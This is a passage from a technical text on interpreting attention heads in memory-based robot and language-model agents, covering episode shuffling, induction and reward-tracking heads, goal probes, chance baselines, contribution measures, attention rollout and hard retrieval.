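Training discourages some of these patterns. After each weight update, Elawady and colleagues shuffled the older episodes in the agent's history and recomputed the cache, because an episode should be equally informative at the beginning and end of a trial. A head that always attended four episodes back would attend to a different episode after every shuffle. Shuffling whole episodes keeps the steps within each one in order, though, so patterns tied to the marker can survive. Shuffling also had a small effect on performance, as the final success rate in ReplicaCAD was 3% lower without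 it.

A researcher can test whether a head matches content or looks back a fixed number of episodes by reordering the episodes of a recorded trial and replaying it. Suppose the current step is in episode 12 and the head gives a score of 0.30 to a step in episode 4, which the researcher then moves to ninth place. If the head matches content, the same image should still get about 0.30. If it has learned to look eight episodes back, its attention will go to whichever episode is now fourth. This is a fair test for ReLIC because the agent saw reordered histories throughout its training. To test whether attention depends on a step's position within its episode, the researcher can keep the image the same and change only its step marker, for example from 57 to 210.

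Averaging a head's scores by position within the episode, over many trials in different houses, can also reveal habits without changing any input. A habit will remain in the average, while matches to particular bowls and kitchens will mostly cancel out. The last steps of successful episodes are an exception because they always show the target, so it makes sense to average twice, counting once from the start of each episode and once from the end.

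In some agents, attention cannot depend on the order of past episodes. Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, compress a sample of steps from each episode into one vector and let a second transformer attend over these vectors. This transformer has no position encoding, so reordering the earlier episodes does not change its output. Its heads are less informative to inspect because each attention score applies to a whole episode rather than a single observation.

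### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it. In a text that contains "Mrs Ramsay", the next "Mrs" leads the head to "Ramsay", which helps the network predict the same name again. Olsson and colleagues (2022) identified these heads as a central mechanism of in-context learning in transformers. An ideal induction head that matches the last n tokens gives equal scores to every past position j that satisfies

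xⱼ₋ₖ = xᵢ₊₁₋ₖ for k = 1, …, n

where i is the current position, and zero to all others. For n = 1 this means that the token just before j is the same as the current one.

Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, built a matching rule of this kind into a transformer that learns from other algorithms' training histories, as in Algorithm Distillation. The context covered at least two episodes, so a match could come from an earlier one. In Key-to-Door, a gridworld where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, the model with this head performed close to optimally with 7.5 million recorded steps. They estimate that ordinary Algorithm Distillation needs 204.8 million, about 27 times as many.

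Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so Zisman and colleagues first trained a network to turn each image into a grid of 16 codes. Two images match only if all 16 codes are the same. As a control, they shuffled the matches so that the head attended to the wrong steps. In a 3D version of Dark Room, the agent with shuffled matches scored 0.51, an agent without the extra layer scored 0.52, and agents with correct matches scored between 0.67 and 0.76. The benefit therefore seems to come from finding the right steps, not from the extra layer itself.

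This is good evidence that an induction head is useful to an agent, but not that ReLIC has one. If the robot walks along a hallway that it also walked along in episode 3, an induction head should attend from each new step to the step after the matching one in the earlier walk. This would appear on an attention map as a diagonal streak below the main diagonal. A head that attends to bowls would instead produce a cluster of columns where a bowl was in view.

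One can measure induction by finding the most similar earlier image for each step and comparing attention on the five steps after that image with attention on the five before it. An induction head should attend more to the steps after it. Comparing only single steps would not work well, because neighbouring images are almost the same. Even a real induction head in ReLIC would have limited information to copy, because the agent's tokens do not contain its actions. The network would have to infer an earlier turn from changes in the view or position reading.

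### Heads that track reward

Some heads in language models change their attention when the reward for an earlier attempt changes. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) have a language model attempt a task repeatedly while its weights stay fixed. Each attempt corresponds to an episode, and before each one the prompt lists the model's earlier answers with a numerical reward for each.

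Researchers looked for reward-tracking heads in the language model Qwen3-32B on 100 creative writing tasks. For each task, they took five earlier attempts and built two prompts that differed only in the rewards. Each attempt received a random reward of 1 or 10 in the first prompt and a reward of 1 in the second. For each of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers, they measured the average attention on the text of each attempt, subtracted the value from the prompt with equal rewards, and correlated the result with the random reward. Because the rewards were random, the quality of the writing cannot explain a correlation.

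Song and colleagues found a significant correlation between attention and reward in 597 heads (29.1%), when chance alone would produce about 102. Of these, 249 attended more to attempts with a high reward and 348 more to attempts with a low one. Most of the significant heads near the output favoured low rewards, while heads that favoured high rewards were more common in the middle layers. They see a parallel to classical reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from both successes and failures.

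Some of the 597 heads may respond strongly to reward, but the count does not show how many. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of only 0.09 is significant at the 5% level, and it explains less than 1% of the variation in attention. The experiment also shows only that the reward changes where these heads attend. In a separate test, Song and colleagues found that performance dropped when they set all rewards to zero, so the model uses the rewards in some way, though not necessarily through these heads.

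The same experiment would not work on ReLIC, because its tokens contain no reward to change. A researcher could still compare attention to successful and failed episodes, correcting for their different lengths. But more attention to successful episodes might have nothing to do with success, because every successful search ends with the target in view and the head may just be attending to views of the target.

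## From a score to an image, a place and an event

An attention map identifies a past step only by its column number. To find out whether a head attends to bowls, to the ends of successful searches or to something irrelevant, a researcher has to look up what the camera showed at that step, where the robot was and what happened. The lookup is simple, but errors are easy to miss because a frame one step off looks almost the same as the right one.

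### Looking up a step

1. Turn the column into a step of the trial. ReLIC puts the sink's key before the history, so column 0 is the sink and column 1 is the first step. If the agent has discarded part of its history, add the number of discarded steps. Gupta and colleagues, for example, tested an agent that kept only the latest 6,000 steps in its cache. At step 10,000, the oldest entry in that cache belongs to step 4,001.
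2. Turn the step of the trial into an episode and a step within it. If the first three episodes lasted 120, 500 and 45 steps, step 640 is the 20th step of episode 3. Maps from a training run also need the original episode numbers, because the cache then holds the older episodes in shuffled order.
3. Fetch the camera frame, at the resolution the network received. A target may cover only ten pixels of it, so a sharper image could show a person an object that the network could not detect.
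4. Fetch the robot's pose, which is its position and heading.
5. Fetch the goal at that time, which is part of the token.
6. Label the event. The simulator already counts the target's pixels to decide whether a search succeeded, so a program can record the same count for all 20 object types at every step. It can also record stops, successes and the first entry into each room.

Here is an invented result for one head at one decision, with a bowl as the current goal.

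| Step of the trial | Score | Episode and step | Goal at the time | Types in view | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.21 | 3, 20 | apple | bowl, tuna can | Robot passes a counter |
| 641 | 0.19 | 3, 21 | apple | bowl | Robot passes the same counter |
| 1,388 | 0.08 | 11, 74 | bowl | bowl | Robot stops, success |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1, 1 | strawberry | none | Trial begins |

Steps 640 and 641 suggest that the head retrieves an observation of a bowl the robot passed while searching for an apple. Step 1,388 is harder to interpret because its token contains both an image of a bowl and the goal "bowl", and the head could be matching either. Step 1 shows no object and may be an attention sink.

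The pixel count shows whether an object was in view, but not whether the vision network detected it. Elawady and colleagues tuned that network on about 21,000 images, each labeled with the object types that covered more than ten pixels. The resulting classifier could also label the recorded frames. If it misses a tuna can that covers 12 pixels, the attention head probably had little to match, and the step should not count as a missed sighting.

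### Lines on a map of the house

Elawady and colleagues combined most of this information in one overhead drawing of the robot's paths. Each earlier episode is a coloured curve, a blue circle marks the robot's current position, and green crosses mark the objects of the target type. Black lines run from the circle to the points in the history that one inter-episode head attends to, and lines with higher scores are more opaque. The frame with the highest score appears on top of the map. A second drawing repeats this for all 20 object types and shows the two top-scoring frames for each.

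Each line ends where the robot was when it captured the frame, which may be far from the object in the frame. The robot could have seen a bowl from across the room, or passed beside one while facing the other way. A line ending near a green cross is therefore only weak evidence that the frame shows the object, and readers need to check the frame itself. A short arrow at the end of each line, showing the robot's heading, would help.

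Opacity, like a cut-off, can hide attention that is spread over many frames of one object. Twenty lines with a score of 0.025 each are nearly invisible individually. Where they overlap, they add up to about 40% opacity, close to the true total of 50%. But if the robot was moving sideways past the object, the lines fan out and stay faint.

The map also contains information that the agent never received. Its position reading starts from zero in every episode, so drawing all the paths on one map requires the true starting position (x₀, y₀) and heading θ₀ of each episode. A reading of u metres forward and v metres to the left then corresponds to this point in the house:

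x = x₀ + u cos θ₀ − v sin θ₀

y = y₀ + u sin θ₀ + v cos θ₀

Suppose episode 3 starts at (4, 2) with a heading of 90 degrees, and the robot reaches a counter at (4, 5) after 3 metres. Episode 9 starts at (10, 5) with a heading of 180 degrees, and the robot reaches the same counter after 6 metres. The agent's readings for the counter are (3, 0) in episode 3 and (6, 0) in episode 9.

Elawady and colleagues do not say how they obtained the common coordinates, either in the paper or in the instructions for their code. The likely source is the simulator, which tracks the robot's true position. Lines from several episodes that meet in one kitchen therefore show the reader that the frames come from the same place, but not that the network has inferred this.

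The agent in *Scene Memory Transformer for Embodied Agents in Long-Horizon Tasks* (Fang, Toshev and colleagues, 2019) had a common coordinate system, but only within one episode. It stored one vector for each past step, and its policy attended over all of them. At every step, the agent converted all stored poses into coordinates relative to the robot's current position and heading, so a stored view of a sofa came with its present distance and direction. This works because all poses in an episode have the same origin, unlike poses from different ReLIC episodes.

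The design helped in a task where the robot had 500 steps to find as many of six types of large object as it could. With this design, the robot found 74.2% of the types present, compared with 62.6% with a recurrent network. A version that kept the same memory but replaced attention with the largest value at each position across all stored vectors found only 60.6%, so selecting among past steps evidently mattered, not just storing them. Fang and colleagues also drew the robot's paths from above, with the target objects marked but without attention scores. They inferred the use of memory from behaviour, such as the robot not entering a room twice.

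### The goal probe

A map for one goal cannot show that the head attends to bowls because the goal is a bowl, since it might attend to the same kitchen frames whatever the goal. Elawady and colleagues tested this with a goal probe. They added one more step to the trial of 19 episodes and 2,455 steps, and repeated this with each of the 20 object types as the goal. In the drawing that covers all types, the added step is the first of a new episode, so any past step the head attends to must come from an earlier episode.

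The keys and values of the past steps are the same in all 20 versions, so any difference between the rows must come from the new goal. The probe takes little compute because each goal requires processing only one new token. In layers after the first, however, the query already contains information that earlier layers retrieved, so a head in layer 3 may respond to the goal only because a head in layer 1 did.

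Elawady and colleagues conclude that the agent can recall several instances of the target type from its history. They call the head in the second drawing an object detection head, which implies that it matches the goal with objects in past images. But the head could instead match the goal with past goals. It would then still attend to frames that show the target if those past searches succeeded, as the search at step 1,388 in the invented table did.

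Comparing types that were past goals with types that were not could separate these explanations. If each of the 19 episodes had a goal chosen at random from the 20 types, a given type had a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of never being the goal. On average, the robot would never have been asked to find seven or eight types. If the head still attends to frames of these types when they become the goal, it cannot be matching past goals. Elawady and colleagues probed all 20 types but did not report the two groups separately.

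Object types missing from the house provide another control. A few of the 20 types are probably absent, since a house can hold several objects of one type. If the goal is a strawberry and the house has none, a head that detects objects should attend to the attention sink. Strong attention to particular frames would mean the head is responding to something else, perhaps an apple that looks similar at ten pixels.

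The probe also makes it possible to remove attention that has nothing to do with the goal. Let aᵢ(g) be the score of past step i when the goal is g. The goal-specific part is

dᵢ(g) = aᵢ(g) − the average of aᵢ(h) over the 19 other goals h

Suppose a head gives one past step an attention weight of 0.20 when the goal is a bowl and 0.19 on average for other goals, and gives another step 0.06 for the bowl and 0 for other goals. The first step has the darkest line on the map, but only 0.01 of its weight is specific to the bowl, compared with 0.06 for the second step.

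### Comparing the hits with chance

Maps and top-scoring frames invite the reader to notice hits and overlook misses. Counting them is better. Take an invented case in which a bowl is visible in 60 of the 2,455 past steps and in 7 of the 10 steps with the highest scores. If the head picked ten steps at random, the expected number with a bowl would be

10 × 60/2,455 = 0.24

Seven is about 29 times as many. The chance of getting seven or more from ten independent random picks is less than one in a billion.

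A second measure uses the whole row instead of the top ten. If the 60 bowl steps together receive 40% of the attention on the history, they get about 16 times their even share of 2.4%. This measure also works for a head that spreads its attention over many views of the bowl.

The one-in-a-billion figure is far too small because neighbouring frames are not independent. Each movement is small, so a bowl usually stays in view for several steps. Neighbouring frames also have similar keys, so when one gets a high score, the frames around it tend to as well. If the 60 steps come from five visits of 12 steps each, the seven hits may be consecutive frames from a single visit, and the other three top-scoring steps may come from one stretch of corridor. The top-scoring steps would then cover only two places, one of which had a bowl.

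There are fairer ways to test the result:

- Count visits instead of steps. Treat each unbroken run of bowl frames as one visit and each cluster of high scores as one pick. In the example, one of two picks was a hit, and the head found one of the five visits.
- Shift the row in time. Slide all the scores along the history by the same number of steps, wrapping around at the end, and count the hits again. This keeps the clusters intact but breaks any link between the scores and the images. Seven consecutive frames fit into a 12-step visit in six ways, so about 30 of the 2,455 possible positions give seven hits. The chance is then about 1.2%.
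- Use the rows for other goals. Keep the list of bowl frames and count how many of them are in the top ten when the goal is a tuna can or an apple. If these rows have as many hits as the row for the bowl, the goal is not what draws the head to those frames.

The shift test can wrongly pass a head that attends by position. For example, a head that always attends to the last steps of each episode would pass if the bowl happened to be in view at several of them, because shifting the row moves the scores away from the episode ends. Comparing goals avoids this problem, since such a head attends to the same steps in all 20 rows. However, even the best result for a single goal, ranking first among 20, happens by chance 5% of the time, so the comparison has to cover all the object types in the house. Some overlap between rows is normal, because objects that share a counter also share hits.

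If a researcher tests all 32 heads and none responds to objects, there is still about a one in three chance that at least one will pass a test at the 1.2% level. Researchers usually address this by choosing the head on one trial and measuring it on others, in different houses. Elawady and colleagues show one trial and report no hit counts, so their drawings are good evidence that such a head can exist but do not show how reliably it finds objects.

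### Button presses and a lifted block

Events are easier to check in manipulation tasks, where the important moments are few and short. *NativeMEM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot arm a memory of its own camera images. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and a written instruction into movements. It compresses each past frame from each camera into one token, adds new frames three times per second, and can attend to more than 160 past frames. Because there are several cameras, the researcher has to link each memory token to a camera as well as a time.

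In the Click Buttons task, the robot must press buttons in a given order without repeating any. In Put Back Block, it moves a block from its pad to the centre and must later return it to the same pad. Wang and colleagues drew a heatmap of attention, with the time of each stored frame on the horizontal axis and the time of each action on the vertical axis. In Click Buttons, the columns with high attention line up with the three presses. In Put Back Block, attention concentrates on the moment the robot lifted the block, when the correct pad was still evident.

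They also visualized which parts of each image went into its memory token. For Put Back Block, these were mainly the block and its pad. This links each frame to a region within it, which is useful when a frame shows several objects.

Wang and colleagues do not state which heads their heatmaps show, and they give no chance baseline. Frames of a press may also look unusual, in which case a head that favours unusual frames would produce the same columns. All of this attention stays within one attempt at the task, unlike the attention in ReLIC's map.

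They did, however, test versions of the policy with less memory. The table shows success rates in simulation, each from 100 attempts.

| Memory | Click Buttons | Click Buttons (hard) | Swap Blocks | Put Back Block | Observe and Pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 seconds | 26% | 87% | 0% | 18% | 39% |
| Last 6 seconds | 80% | 88% | 0% | 18% | 44% |
| One frame every 2 seconds | 83% | 63% | 91% | 24% | 9% |
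| Full | 94% | 88% | 94% | 100% | 44% |

The results for Put Back Block fit the heatmap well. With only the last six seconds in memory, success falls from 100% to 18%, presumably because the lift is no longer stored. It also falls to 24% when the policy stores one frame every two seconds, which can miss a brief lift. Swap Blocks also needs the long history, but it can still be done with frames stored two seconds apart.

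In the hard version of Click Buttons, the buttons all have the same colour, so the policy has to rely on their positions and on what it has already done. Yet a two-second memory does almost as well as the full one (87% against 88%). If a heatmap for this version also showed attention to all three presses, most of that attention would go to events the policy could do without. An attended frame can therefore show something relevant without changing the action. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the ordinary version needs more memory than the hard one.

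Event labels should also record outcomes, as one of the real-robot tests shows. The robot scanned three grocery items in four attempts because it failed to grasp the third at first. A person then added a fourth item, and the robot scanned it and stopped. A policy that only counted attempts would have treated the job as finished before scanning the fourth item. The published heatmaps cover only Click Buttons and Put Back Block, so they don't show whether the policy attended to the failed grasp or to the completed scans.

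### Memories without single steps

The lookup fails when the memory doesn't have a separate entry for each step. Memo, an agent built by Gupta and colleagues, creates 32 summary tokens for every 256 steps. After 2,455 steps, it would hold 288 summary tokens from nine full segments, plus the 151 most recent observations. A high score on the 100th summary token points to segment 4, which covers steps 769 to 1,024.

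The researcher can try to trace the score further, because the network produced the summary token by attending to the steps of its segment, and a replay also provides the scores from that moment. If the current step gives the token a score of 0.5 and the token gave step 800 a score of 0.1, their product, 0.05, is a rough estimate of the link between the current step and step 800. But the token also attended to earlier summaries, and Memo passes every summary through the whole network a second time before storing it. Gupta and colleagues found that the agent performed poorly without this second pass, so the pass probably changes the summary's content substantially.

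The network writes a summary before it receives the goals of later episodes, so its attention during writing cannot depend on those goals. Only the attention from the current step to the summaries can respond to the current goal. The goal probe still works, but it can only show whether attention moves to segments in which the target was visible. If the five bowl visits from the invented case fall into five of the nine segments, a random pick is right 56% of the time, so a hit is weak evidence.

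Memo also has no learned sink, unlike the full-history agent it was compared with. Its heads may therefore put surplus attention on summary tokens, so a high score on a summary token does not necessarily mean that its content is useful.

Linear attention removes the past tokens altogether. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transformers*, used it in a robot that searches for an object named in words. Each head keeps a matrix S whose size never changes. At every step, the head updates S with the current key k and value v, then multiplies its query by S to get its output. In the simplest version, the update adds the product of key and value:

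Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

qₜᵀSₜ = Σ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢᵀ, over all steps i up to t

The second line shows that each past value still has a weight, qₜ · kᵢ, even though the agent no longer stores the value separately. A researcher who saves the keys during a replay can compute these weights and draw them like an attention map. The weights can be negative and need not add up to one, although Zhang and colleagues tested one version that makes the keys and queries positive and normalises the result.

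Their better-performing versions also correct and fade the old content:

Sₜ = γₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − γₜSₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

Here γ controls how much of the old matrix remains and β how strongly the new value is written. Both lie between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the matrix already returns for that key. As a result, the weight of a past step depends on everything that came after it:

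wᵢ = βᵢ qₜᵀ Mₜ Mₜ₋₁ … Mᵢ₊₁ kᵢ, with Mⱼ = γⱼ(I − βⱼkⱼkⱼᵀ)

Suppose the robot faces a bowl for ten steps, every frame has the same key of length 1, γ is 1 and β is 0.5. The last frame has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, and the first about 0.001. Softmax attention would give all ten frames the same score. A map of these weights would therefore highlight the end of each sighting, and a hit count based on the map would depend on the update rule as well as the content of the frames.

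In their tests, the best linear-attention agent succeeded in 36.4% of searches, compared with 30.1% for the strongest transformer. Its memory is harder to inspect, but with the saved keys, β and γ, the researcher can change the goal in the current step, recompute the weights and run the goal probe as before. The best version splits each of its four heads into four sub-states with their own keys and gates, so each layer has 16 rows to compute instead of four. Each search was a single episode, so the results don't show whether such a memory could support improvement over a whole trial.

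## What an attention score does not tell

Elawady and colleagues present ReLIC's attention patterns as evidence that the agent uses its history. The agent's rising success rate supports this claim for whole trials, but a high attention score is much weaker evidence that the agent used a particular observation in a single decision. Suppose a robot is looking for a bowl and a head gives its highest score to a frame with a bowl in view. The frame may add almost nothing to the head's output, its token may mostly hold information from other steps, or the head may pass on that there was a bowl but not where it was.

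### Scores and contributions

A head multiplies each step's value by its score, so a high score on a tiny value has little effect. Let aᵢ be the score of past step i, vᵢ its value and W the head's output matrix. The transformed value fᵢ = vᵢW is the vector the head would add to the residual stream if step i had a score of 1. The head's output is

y = Σ aᵢfᵢ

and the term aᵢfᵢ is the contribution of step i. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a contribution by its length, aᵢ‖fᵢ‖, where ‖fᵢ‖ is the length of the transformed value. Here is an invented row of three past steps.

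| Past step | Score | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: corridor | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B: bowl | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| C: apple | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The corridor has eight times the bowl's weight on an attention map, but the vector the bowl adds to the head's output is two and a half times as long as the corridor's. ReLIC's attention sink is the extreme case because its value is fixed at zero, so it adds nothing to the output however much attention it receives.

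Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT, an early language model that reads a whole text at once, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of the transformed value typically varied by about 22% around its average. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. BERT puts very high scores on the token that separates two paragraphs, and earlier researchers had been puzzled that changing those scores barely affected its predictions. This happened because the higher a head's score on a separator, the shorter the separator's transformed value tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out.

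Common words in BERT also had shorter transformed value vectors than rare ones, while their attention scores had almost nothing to do with how common they were. Some observations are common in a robot's history too, such as frames of bare corridor. If ReLIC treats these frames as BERT treats common words, its attention maps overstate how much they contribute to the output. Elawady and colleagues plotted only the scores, so their maps cannot show whether this happens.

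Translation lets researchers check attention against known answers, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a translation transformer and, for each English word, picked the German word with either the highest score or the longest contribution. When they matched German words to the English word the network had just read, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% for scores and 25.0% for contributions, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard word-alignment program. The improvement is modest, and long contributions don't guarantee a sensible match. Picking the layer with the longest contributions also gave 25.0% in that test, but 83.0% when they matched German words to the English word the network was about to produce.

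For the 2,455-step trial, storing the values of all 32 heads takes another 10 MB, so a researcher can easily draw a contribution map next to the attention map. The contribution map is most useful for comparing different steps within one row. The goal probe mostly compares the same step across goals, and the scores are enough for that because the transformed value of a past step does not depend on the current goal. If a step's score doubles when the goal changes from an apple to a bowl, its contribution doubles too.

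Length ignores direction, though. Suppose three contributions are (0.2, 0), (−0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1). The two longest cancel, and the output is just the third. A better measure of each step's share is how far its contribution points along the output:

cᵢ = aᵢ(fᵢ · y)/‖y‖²

These shares add up to one, and a step whose contribution opposes the others gets a negative share. In the example, the shares are 0, 0 and 1. They still describe only what goes into one head's output, not whether later layers use it.

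### Different scores, same output

Quite different rows of scores can produce exactly the same output. Take three past steps whose values are single numbers: 1, 2 and 3.

| Row | Score of step with value 1 | Score of step with value 2 | Score of step with value 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |

Row 2 puts all its attention on the middle step and row 3 puts none there, yet the rest of the network receives the same number. The rows differ by multiples of (1, −2, 1). Adding a multiple of this to the attention weights doesn't change the output, because 1×1 − 2×2 + 1×3 = 0, or the total attention, because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

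The same reasoning works for any history. Let δᵢ be the change to the score of step i. The output stays the same if

Σ δᵢvᵢ = 0

which is one equation for each number in a value, so 32 in ReLIC. The scores must also still add up to one, which requires Σ δᵢ = 0. That makes 33 equations for 2,455 unknowns, so at least 2,455 − 33 = 2,422 independent changes satisfy them all. Scores cannot be negative either, but the softmax gives every step it can attend to a score above zero, so any change that is small enough is allowed. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved this for transformers in general: once the sequence is longer than the values are wide (by at least two steps, to be exact), the head's output does not determine its scores.

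This result is less damaging than it sounds, because many of the 2,422 changes are harmless, such as moving attention between two nearly identical frames of the same bowl. A row that concentrates on one step can also be the only row that produces its output. In the example, an output of 1 requires putting all the attention on the step with value 1, because any mixture that includes 2 or 3 gives a higher output.

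The trained network may also be unable to produce the other rows. It computes all 2,455 scores from a single query of 32 numbers, and the keys of the past steps are already fixed in the cache. Keeping the 32 numbers of the output fixed generally constrains all 32 numbers of the query, so any alternative row the head could produce would be an isolated case. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts scores as ambiguous only if the head's own computation can produce the alternative.

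The map shows the scores the head used. The proof rules out inferring those scores from the output, as in "the head could only have produced this by attending to the bowl".

Brunner and colleagues suggested a correction called effective attention, which removes the part of an attention row that has no influence on the output. In BERT, whose value vectors have 64 numbers, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens and differs more from it as texts get longer. Effective attention doesn't peak on separator tokens in the middle layers as ordinary attention does, which agrees with the small contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues found for those tokens.

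Effective attention, however, is a poor tool for tracing attention to a camera frame. It depends only on the output and the values, so it can give the highest weight to a step the head ignored. In the example above, all three rows have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which is highest for the step with value 3, even though row 2 has a score of zero for that step. Effective attention weights can also be negative and need not add up to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights form a proper distribution, but they still don't show where the head attended.

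### Mixed tokens and attention rollout

An attention map has one column per step, but from the second layer on, a token can also hold information from earlier steps. A high score on step 900 may therefore be due to something the robot saw at step 300.

Brunner and colleagues estimated how much mixing happens in BERT. For each word, they computed how strongly the vector at its position responds to small changes in each input word, then took the word's own share of the total. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another word had more influence than the word itself at 30% of positions. Yet a linear map trained for the purpose could identify the original word at a position in 93% of cases, so a token can remain recognisable even when most of the influence on it comes from other tokens.

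These percentages do not carry over to ReLIC, which has four layers and cannot attend to later tokens. Most of the mixing in BERT also came from neighbouring words, whereas neighbouring frames in a robot's history are almost identical, so a bowl frame mixed with the frames around it still represents the bowl. An attention score is misleading when the token it points to has picked up information from far away in the history, perhaps from another episode.

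Attention rollout is the best-known attempt to trace such indirect routes. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). In its usual form, it first averages the heads of each layer into one map Ā. It then adds the residual stream, through which a token keeps what it already had, by giving half the weight to Ā and half to the identity matrix I, which links each token only to itself. Finally it multiplies the layers together:

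Â = 0.5 Ā + 0.5 I

R = Â₄Â₃Â₂Â₁

The last row of R estimates how much of each original observation has reached the current step. In the earlier example of an indirect connection, step 900 attends to step 300 with a score of 0.7 and the current step attends to step 900 with 0.8. With two layers and no other route, rollout gives step 300 a weight of 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14.

According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), rollout treats each token as a mixture of the original observations in proportion to the scores. It therefore has the problems described in the earlier sections on contributions and averaging. Rollout does not account for the lengths of the transformed values, so in the table above it would attribute the output mostly to the corridor and very little to the bowl. It also leaves out the feedforward blocks and gives the residual stream half the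 weight whether the heads added a lot or nothing. Averaging merges heads that do different things, though Abnar and Zuidema note that one can also follow heads separately. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of its own propagation rule, not of how the network's hidden vectors change.

Rollout has a further drawback for agents because it does not depend on the action. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that, for image classifiers, rollout produces the same result whichever class the network predicts. A rollout map for ReLIC would be the same for "turn left" as for "stop".

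Long causal histories also distort rollout. In a four-layer network where every step spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier steps, rollout at step 2,455 gives the first step of the trial about 19 times an even share, because every later step has passed on a little of it. The map would have a dark first column that a reader could easily mistake for a sink, although no head prefers that step.

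Rollout has performed poorly in tests on networks with a causal mask. *AtMan* (2023) compared it with a method that suppresses parts of the input and measures how the prediction changes. On a question-answering task where the relevant passage was known, rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the suppression method. On images the scores were 43.6 and 65.5, and rollout highlighted the last two image patches regardless of content, which the paper tentatively attributes to the causal mask. Rollout was designed for classifiers without such a mask, but its performance on masked networks is what matters for an agent.

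Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the scores as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from an observation to the current step. By their formulas, its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. For a 2,455-step trial and four layers, it takes about 24 million times as much computation as rollout, so it is impractical here.

### Recognising an object and locating it

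Even if the head gives a high score to a bowl frame from episode 3, the frame makes a large contribution, and its token is not mixed with anything distant, the robot may still fail to reach the bowl.

Finding the frame is easy. Elawady and colleagues tuned the vision network to recognise the 20 object types, so the token probably contains something close to "bowl in view", which a key can match directly with the goal. The name "object detection head" fits this reading. To work out a route, the network also has to determine where the robot was when it captured the frame and where that is relative to the robot's current position.

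Position readings alone don't show where an old frame was captured relative to the robot's current position, because they restart in every episode. Say the robot captured the bowl frame at (5, 0) in episode 3, and its present reading in episode 9 is (2, 0). Subtracting the two gives a meaningless 3 metres. A second frame from episode 3 that shows the robot's present surroundings would help. If the current view matches one that the robot had in episode 3 at (1, 0), and it was facing forward in both frames, then subtracting those two positions shows that it captured the bowl frame 4 metres straight ahead of where it is now.

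The agent may need two kinds of retrieval, one that matches the goal with objects and one that matches the current view with places. A head of the second kind would attend to the same frames for all 20 goals, so the goal probe would classify it as unrelated to the search, even though it might be what lets the agent use the object's location.

The detected bowl could also serve another purpose. The robot has to stop with a bowl in view to succeed, and images of this house's bowls might help it decide when to stop. A head that helps with this decision would produce the same attention map as one that helps the robot plan a route.

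In the first layer, one test that takes little compute is to change only the position reading in the bowl frame's token and recompute the transformed value. If the vector hardly changes, the head does not pass on where the robot stood, at least not from that reading, and any information the agent has about the location must come from the image or through other heads. If the vector changes, the head's output includes the position, though later layers may not use it. The length of the contribution does not show whether the position is included, because a long vector may encode only "bowl".

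*Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) describes HALO, a policy that Shah, Li and colleagues trained on human demonstrations of household tasks. HALO can attend to up to eight minutes of its own past. In one task, the robot has to fetch an object that it saw earlier on the left or right side of a kitchen counter. When it had to choose a direction, the policy retrieved frames that showed the target, a bottle of olive oil. It also retrieved frames of other places where the bottle usually stands but did not stand this time. An olive-oil detector would not be expected to pick those frames, but they could help a robot choose between two sides. This hints at retrieval that goes beyond detection, but it is one example that the researchers chose to show, and it does not reveal what the policy did with the frames.

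### Low scores and hard retrieval

A low score also does not prove that a step was unimportant. The step may have a long transformed value, like the bowl in the table, or another head may attend to it. Many small scores can also add up. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 2,455 steps, each step scores only about 0.0004, but together they make up the head's whole output.

An earlier step can also act through later ones. Suppose that at the fifth step of an episode the robot retrieves the bowl frame and turns towards the kitchen. By step 40 it may not attend to the frame at all. Yet it is in the hallway because of it, and the token of the fifth step, which later layers can attend to, may still contain what the robot retrieved. On the map, a head that reads that token shows pure intra-episode attention. (Some networks go further and use particular tokens to store computed results.)

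A head's attention scores also do not reliably show how important the head is. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, report that when researchers removed heads from language models, some heads with high scores on neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads for rare words proved essential despite their lower average scores.

Hard retrieval changes some of this by design. In HALO, a retrieval layer compares the query with every memory entry, keeps the k entries that match best and applies the softmax to those alone. All others get a score of exactly zero. With the bowl, corridor and apple from the start, whose exponentials were 7.39, 1.00 and 2.72, keeping the best two gives

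bowl: 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73

apple: 2.72/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.27

and nothing for the corridor. Adding 4,000 more corridor steps changes neither number, while under the ordinary softmax the bowl's share would drop to 0.002.

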